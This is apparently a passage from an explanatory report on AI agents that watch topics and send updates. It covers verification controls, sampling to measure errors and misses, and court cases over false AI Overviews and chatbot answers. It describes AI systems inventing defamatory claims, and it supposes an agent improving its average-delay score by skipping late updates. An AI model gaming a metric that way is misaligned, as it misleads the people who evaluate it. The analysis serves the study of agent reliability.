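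| Expiry | Forgotten or outdated instructions | Misses if monitoring ends too early | ChatGPT tasks can have an end condition |
| Activity log | Failed checks, relevant pages wrongly rejected | Time to read it, and more stored data | Partly, for dots |

**Dates and quoted passages.** Since few people open links, the update itself should contain the most important evidence. An update that included "Tarrowby notice, 4 May 2026: seats made between March and August 2025" would let the parent immediately compare the dates with the label on the seat. Requiring a date would also have helped in the United Airlines case, because a blank date would have been a reason to investigate.

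A language model can misquote a page, but ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear there. The software can't establish that the passage is true or that it supports the agent's claim. It's also unclear how many users would read the passage.

The rule of two independent origins requires separate evidence, not just two articles. The newspaper reports about the Chinese cargo plane would have failed it. Kwon's test with the staff directory supports using a second source if it is independent.

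The rule can cause a harmful delay when a warning is urgent. In the earlier example of a broken buckle, the regulator published its notice three weeks after the owner's post. The rule also needs an exception for official decisions, because a recall notice on the regulator's own site is enough evidence that the regulator issued it.

An "unconfirmed" label lets the agent report the suspected buckle defect immediately without presenting it as established. The label should give the reason for doubt, for example "one owner's post, no notice on the regulator's site today". A general warning on every update would not help the parent judge this one. The evidence that labels work is mixed even for AI systems, as Kwon's tests of "unverified" memories showed. The agent would also have to follow up, or the parent might never learn whether the report was true.

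Tom's Guide advises dot owners to combine routine updates into one daily digest and to set thresholds for immediate alerts, such as a price drop of at least 20%. If events occur evenly through the day, a daily digest reports them an average of 12 hours late. That delay hardly matters for a new restaurant but could matter a lot for a recall. Digests mainly reduce interruptions, since they were not generally more relevant in the older notification tests.

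A digest should also stay available long enough for the user to check it. OpenAI deleted Pulse's summaries after one day unless the user had saved or interacted with them, so a user who became suspicious a week later might have had nothing to check.

**Status reports.** A weekly message could read "28 checks completed, regulator's site opened each time, no new T2 notice". If the message didn't arrive, the parent would have a reason to look at the task. An alert sent only when something breaks is less dependable, because the fault could also stop the alert.

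Tom's Guide recommends the opposite, telling dots not to send progress reports when there is nothing meaningful to say. That makes sense for someone with ten tasks who would otherwise get 520 empty reports a year. One weekly message covering all ten would cut this to 52. Users may still get so used to these messages that they don't notice when one is missing, so the provider should also send an alert whenever a task pauses.

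ChatGPT users can partly build this control themselves by scheduling a second task that checks the regulator's site every Sunday and reports even if it finds nothing. The second task counts toward OpenAI's limit on active tasks, which is three for free users and five for Plus subscribers.

A correction should go to everyone who received the false update, through the same channel, and state what has changed. Many people who read the original would miss a correction at the bottom of the next digest, although putting it there would be less disruptive.

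Standing instructions can outlive the need for them, as when an agent keeps checking a car seat that the child has outgrown. OpenAI lets a monitoring task stop when it meets an end condition, such as the delivery of a package. An instruction without a natural end could expire after a year, provided the agent first asks the user whether to continue. If it ended without a message, the user could wrongly assume it was still running, as with an unnoticed pause.

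Expiry matters more when users didn't write the instruction themselves. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly update, according to OpenAI, and Google shows people suggested monitoring tasks as they search. Stopping an agent doesn't always stop its tasks. Tom's Guide notes that a user who pauses a dot may have to stop its separately scheduled tasks one by one.

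A useful activity log would record each check, the pages the agent opened, any errors, and the agent's reason for not sending an update. It could show that the agent found the recall notice but wrongly decided the notice covered a different seat. The model's written reason may not fully explain its decision, but the list of pages would at least show whether it had opened the notice.

A dot's activity appears as in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Users can also open the dot's cloud computer to see what it is doing, as Engadget reports, but this doesn't help much with a check that runs while they are asleep. The monitoring view that OpenAI added in December shows recent results, though the company's announcement doesn't mention a history of checks that found nothing.

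### How many updates are enough to check?

A reviewer can estimate how often an agent is wrong by checking a random sample of its updates. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. This comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of updates checked to get an upper limit at 95% confidence.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent updates are all correct is (1 − p)^n. With a 5% error rate, the chance that 60 updates are all correct is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and a higher error rate would make it lower. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n when p is small.

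| Updates checked, with no errors | Error rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error among the 60 would raise the upper limit to about 8%. The limit is also valid only if the person checking catches every mistake. If they catch only half, the upper limit is about 10% even when they find no errors in the 60.

Which updates are checked matters as much as how many. Checking only surprising updates would probably make the agent look worse than it is. Because error rates can vary by topic, an auditor might want to establish a 1% upper limit on the error rate for each of 20 topics. That would take 300 error-free updates per topic, or 6,000 in total. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 1,000 hours, which is realistic for a large company but not for one user. A parent who gets one update a week would need more than a year to receive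 60.

### Measuring misses and delay

Sampling the agent's updates can't reveal misses, because a miss produces no update. An auditor could instead sample the checks that produced no update and search for anything the agent should have reported. But if only one in 1,000 of those checks missed something, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000 to find three misses.

Outside testers could do better by starting with events whose dates they can verify. For example, they could instruct an agent to watch for recalls of several kinds of product, wait for regulators to publish some, and compare the official times with the times of the agent's updates. They would have to give the instructions before the recalls, because an agent that searches for an old event will also find later coverage of it.

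Scheduled events, such as election results and product launches, are easier to plan around, but an agent may know when to look for them, so a good test would also include unexpected events. It could include a made-up product too, like the Tarrowby T2, for which any recall update would be a false alarm.

Suppose regulators publish 200 relevant notices during such a test, with these results:

| When the correct update arrived | Notices | Share |
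|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 60 | 30% |
| After one hour but within a day | 80 | 40% |
| After more than a day | 30 | 15% |
| Never | 30 | 15% |

The miss rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points if the notices are independent. The testers should keep the 30 misses in the table when they report delays. Otherwise an agent could improve its average delay by not sending updates that would have arrived late.

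Testers should also allow for each service's schedule. Recurring ChatGPT tasks can run at most once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the free plan. If events occurred at random times, even a perfect agent would report them about 30 minutes late on average with hourly runs, or 12 hours late with daily runs. OpenAI lets users share a task's instructions and schedule without its earlier results or their saved memories, which would help testers run identical tasks from several accounts. Long-running tasks would still need separate tests, because errors in an agent's notes can accumulate.

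### What users can check themselves

Users can compare dates, open the link before an expensive decision, and review their task list once a month. For anything serious, they can also keep one independent source. The parent, for example, could register the seat with the manufacturer to have another way of hearing about a recall if the agent stopped working.

A user can test a task that watches an inbox by sending it a harmless message that meets its conditions. This shows whether the trigger and notification work, but not whether the agent would recognize a badly worded recall notice. A user testing a dot should clearly mark the message as a test, because the dot might save it as a fact that the user can't delete individually.

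Only the provider can notify everyone who received a false update, detect a fault that has stopped thousands of tasks, or sample updates across all its users. It also has records that outsiders lack. OpenAI says a completed task in Chat can count toward a user's allowance even when it posts no update, so its systems must record at least some of these runs. Showing users the time of the last successful check would therefore be a small addition, and it would let the parent see that a task had stopped in March.

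## What does the law say about false updates and about monitoring people?

A false update can harm the user who acts on it and the person or company it describes, even if that person or company never sees it. Most of the relevant lawsuits so far come from people and companies that AI search or a chatbot described falsely. None of the rulings discussed here concerned an information agent, but two concerned AI Mode, where Google's agents run.

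### Links and written answers

Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* explains that search engines in most countries are partly protected from liability for their results because the results point to other people's websites. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, a search engine is usually liable for other people's content only if it knows the content is illegal and fails to remove it.

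Suppose a blogger falsely claims that the Tarrowby T2's buckle failed a safety test. If Google lists the post, Tarrowby can sue the blogger, and Google can argue that it only helped people find the page. But suppose the model reads an accurate page about Tarrowby and an accurate page about another company's fraud trial, then writes that Tarrowby is on trial for fraud. Neither page's writer has done anything wrong, so Tarrowby can only sue the company that runs the AI.

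Most of the American lawsuits resemble the second case. In Murray v. Alphabet, a Utah man claims that an AI Overview accused him of sex crimes and that the accusations appeared nowhere else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in such cases usually claim that the AI composed the allegations itself rather than repeating someone else's mistake.

### Four decisions in Germany

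German regional courts have gone further than American ones in deciding whether an AI answer is Google's own statement.

| Court | Date | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 29 September 2025 | An AI Overview invented customer criticism of a company | Google must stop showing the claim |
| Munich | 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews linked two publishers to scams | Google must stop making most of the claims |
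| Berlin | 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes | The perfume company lost |
| Aachen | 24 September 2026 | AI Mode attributed another man's crime to a doctor | Google must stop, but can still challenge the order |

The Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), gives the most detailed reasoning. The case began with searches, suggested by Google's autocomplete, that combined a publisher's trading name with the German word for "scam". The Overviews answered "yes" and described subscription traps. Their listed source, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

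Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the Overviews had their own wording and structure, gave advice, and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also pointed out that Google could compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. For a search engine, that is easier than investigating whether a stranger's blog post is true.

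Google also argued that users could open the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person who makes a false statement is liable even if readers could find the truth with more research. It compared an Overview to a headline on a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article. The very low click rate in the Pew study suggests that the court was realistic about how people read Overviews.

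The publishers lost on one Overview's claim that connected them with a debt-collection business. The court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google did have to provide evidence for more damaging factual claims, such as that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. An agent that turns forum complaints into a firm statement about a company could create the same problem for its provider.

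Google's system was producing different text by the time of the hearing, but the court still issued an order because the old claims could reappear. Google announced an appeal and then settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

The doctor in Aachen left his post as a hospital's chief physician in June 2026. In late August, a colleague told him that AI Mode was giving a detailed account of his departure. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that the account included sexual harassment of his secretary, a suspended prison sentence and a six-figure severance payment. The events apparently involved another former senior employee, and the news articles that Google linked to never named the doctor. Google reviewed his complaint and declined to act. The court then adopted the Munich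 court's reasoning and issued an emergency order without first hearing from Google.

An information agent could easily make this mistake. If a user asked for news about the hospital, the agent might find the doctor's departure and the other man's conviction in the same week and report them as one event.

The Berlin case was a trademark dispute in which a perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, and had neither controlled the content of the answers nor used the brands in its own commercial communication.

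Search Engine Journal concludes that German courts have described the same product in incompatible ways. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, finds the Munich and Berlin decisions easier to reconcile, because the perfume answers largely matched their sources while the Overviews about the publishers went well beyond theirs. The legal questions also differed, so a court can find that Google did not advertise perfume and still find that it made a false statement about a publisher.

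The law is less clear when an agent accurately summarizes a false page. The Munich court held Google responsible even for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because Google's system had turned them into new statements of its own. An update that began "One blogger claims" would probably be easier to defend than one that stated the claim as fact, but none of these courts ruled on that difference.

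### Does someone have to complain first?

In the Munich case, the publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Because Google had been warned and had not checked the text, the court did not have to decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained.

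The Hamburg court did limit liability in this way. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), it attributed the Overview directly to Google but did not hold Google liable for every error. Google had to react once the company showed specifically that the claim was false. Google had ignored a request to remove the claim and had no solid source for it in court.

A rule based on complaints works reasonably well for search results, which anyone can look up, but less well for private updates, because the people they describe may not know they exist. The doctor in Aachen found out only because a colleague told him, and he could then run the search himself. If the colleague had received the story as an update, the doctor could not have reproduced it by searching, and Google would have received no complaint.

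### Lawsuits in the United States and Canada

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has an unusually clear claim of financial harm. It noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company and four of its officers sued Google over both the AI Overview and autocomplete.

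The case has produced no reported decision on whether Google is liable. Google tried to move it to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a letter from the company suing Google, which claimed more than $24 million in damages, had already shown Google that a federal court could hear the case.

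Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, sued Google in Delaware over AI outputs that accused him of rape, assault and other crimes. Google did not contend that the accusations were true. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams allowed the case to continue, which under Delaware's rules only required Starbuck to describe facts that could conceivably support his claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) quotes much of her reasoning.

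A defamation claim requires that somebody other than the plaintiff received the statement. To show this, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's AI, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its figure. The judge accepted the figure for now because the AI might have had access to such records, but Starbuck may have trouble proving it later. Receipt should be easier to prove for an information agent's updates, because the provider needs some record of where to deliver each one.

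In the earlier Georgia case Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and the journalist did not believe it. The court ruled for OpenAI after examining evidence about how the journalist had received the claim. Judge Adams did not follow that ruling at this early stage, because her court had no such evidence yet and Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that the reader believed the statement.

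A person who receives an update may have less reason to doubt it than that journalist had to doubt the chatbot. A journalist experimenting with a chatbot expects some errors, whereas someone who has set an agent to watch a topic has chosen to rely on it. But a user who has already received several false alarms would have good reason to be sceptical, and a court might consider those alarms too.

Other plaintiffs claim that an AI system kept making false statements, or that the damage came before they could correct them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the case of James Keene, an author and former FBI operative. He claims that Google said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although Wikipedia did not say that. He also claims that false statements continued until late September 2026, long after he had complained. A federal court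 in Illinois let part of his case proceed that month.

In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million, claiming that an AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He says he learned of the error when a First Nation cancelled his concert over it. The First Nation later apologized. No court had tested his claims when Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* described the lawsuit.

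### Users who rely on an update

A Canadian tribunal considered a user's reliance on a chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this.

Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, so, as in Munich, a link to the correct information did not protect the company. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages.

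The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. More importantly, Air Canada was informing its own customer about its own fares, and it could easily have known the right answer. If Google's agent wrongly tells the parent that no recall covers their car seat, it is passing on information about another company's product. The parent would have to show that Google owed them a duty of care, that relying on the update was reasonable, and that the error caused the harm. This would be especially hard if the agent missed a recall and sent nothing, because the parent could have relied only on Google's general promise to monitor the subject.

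Disclaimers probably protect a provider more against claims from its users than against claims from the people it describes. Users have accepted the provider's terms and Tarrowby has not, although consumer law in many countries limits how much liability a company can exclude. In a defamation case, a warning matters mainly because it may affect whether readers believe the statement.

Google's help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes, but that warning does not settle whether Google is liable for them. Judge Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because she could not tell which warnings the readers had seen. The Munich court found that the Overviews themselves contained no sign that they might be unreliable. A one-line notification has even less room for a warning. If the warning appears only on a settings page, the user may have read it months before the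 false update arrived.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some police work. An agent that watches for concert tickets or product recalls would not normally count as high-risk. But an agent that an employer set up to monitor and evaluate its staff might count, because the classification depends on the use.

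Article 50, on transparency, applies more widely. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private update to one user probably does not count as informing the public. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026.

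None of these transparency duties requires an update to be accurate. The parent would know that an AI system wrote the message about the recall, but not whether the dates were right. According to LG München I, the Act at most let the publishers in Munich complain to a supervisory authority, so they had to rely on ordinary German law.

### Publishers and their content

Publishers also complain that even accurate AI summaries draw readers away from their sites. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, argued that Google broke US antitrust law by making publishers accept AI Overviews of their content to stay in its search results. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both lawsuits. He wrote that publishers only expected Google to send them visitors, and "an expectation is not an agreement", as The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg,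 Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews* reports. He expressed some sympathy for the publishers but thought legislators would have to address the problem. Penske may file its case again, according to TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*.

European regulators have been more active. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features.

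An opt-out would give publishers more control, but it could make Google's agents less reliable. If reputable publishers could leave AI Mode without losing their place in ordinary search, many might do so, and the agents would have to rely more on the sites that stayed.

### The user's privacy and the person being watched

Unlike a single search, a standing instruction shows an interest that has lasted for weeks or months. "Keep me updated on new treatments for Parkinson's disease" suggests that the user or a relative is ill. "Alert me when a one-bedroom flat comes up near my office" might be the first sign of a separation, and a notification on a locked phone could reveal it to the user's partner.

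The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a provider to have a legal basis for processing such data and gives extra protection to health information. Users can generally ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected or data deleted. These rights should cover the private notes a dot saves, even though its owner can't edit them one by one in the product.

The same law protects people whom an agent monitors, often even when the information about them is already public. It does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, so a user who follows news about an old friend may have no duties under it. That exemption doesn't extend to the company that provides the tool. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that a search engine must sometimes remove links from the results for a person's name. People could try to use the same principle against an agent,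 but they would first have to discover that somebody was monitoring them.

Companies can't use these rights. The Munich court held that the GDPR did not apply to the publishers because they were not natural persons. The doctor in Aachen was a natural person, but the order he obtained rested on the German right of personality, which protects a person's reputation.

Harassment law depends more on what the user does and how it affects the other person. In England and Wales, harassing one person requires a course of conduct, which means conduct on at least two occasions. The law's examples of stalking include watching someone and monitoring their use of the internet. It is uncertain how a court would count one standing instruction that leads to hundreds of automatic checks. A user could argue that they acted only once, but that argument would weaken each time they read an update and left the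 monitoring running. It might also be difficult to show that the monitoring caused the other person alarm or distress if they never learned of it.

The companies' rules are stricter than this in some respects. Google's generative AI policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization. A ban on every instruction that names a person would go too far, because journalists and voters have good reasons to follow what a minister does in office. It would also be easy to avoid, since someone who wanted to know where a former partner would be on Friday could ask for updates on the band the partner plays in, without naming anyone.

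None of the lawsuits described here involved a user monitoring another person with an information agent. The person being monitored would rarely have the evidence to sue, because only the user and the provider can see the instruction and the updates.

### When nobody has just asked a question

In the Munich case, someone typed a company's name and the word "scam" before the Overview appeared. An information agent sends an update when it classifies the news as important, at a time the user did not choose. Tarrowby could argue that this makes Google more like a newspaper sending an alert than a search engine answering a query. Google could reply that it only delivered what the user had requested, on a subject the user chose. The decisions described here do not settle which comparison is better. Apple's false news notifications don't settle it either, because Apple withdrew them before any court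 had ruled.

The remedy is also unsettled. An order to stop showing a false Overview protects everyone who searches afterwards. But if an agent has already told 500 people that Tarrowby is on trial for fraud, the same order would only stop it from repeating the claim. A court would also have to order a correction, but the German orders only required Google to stop making the claims.
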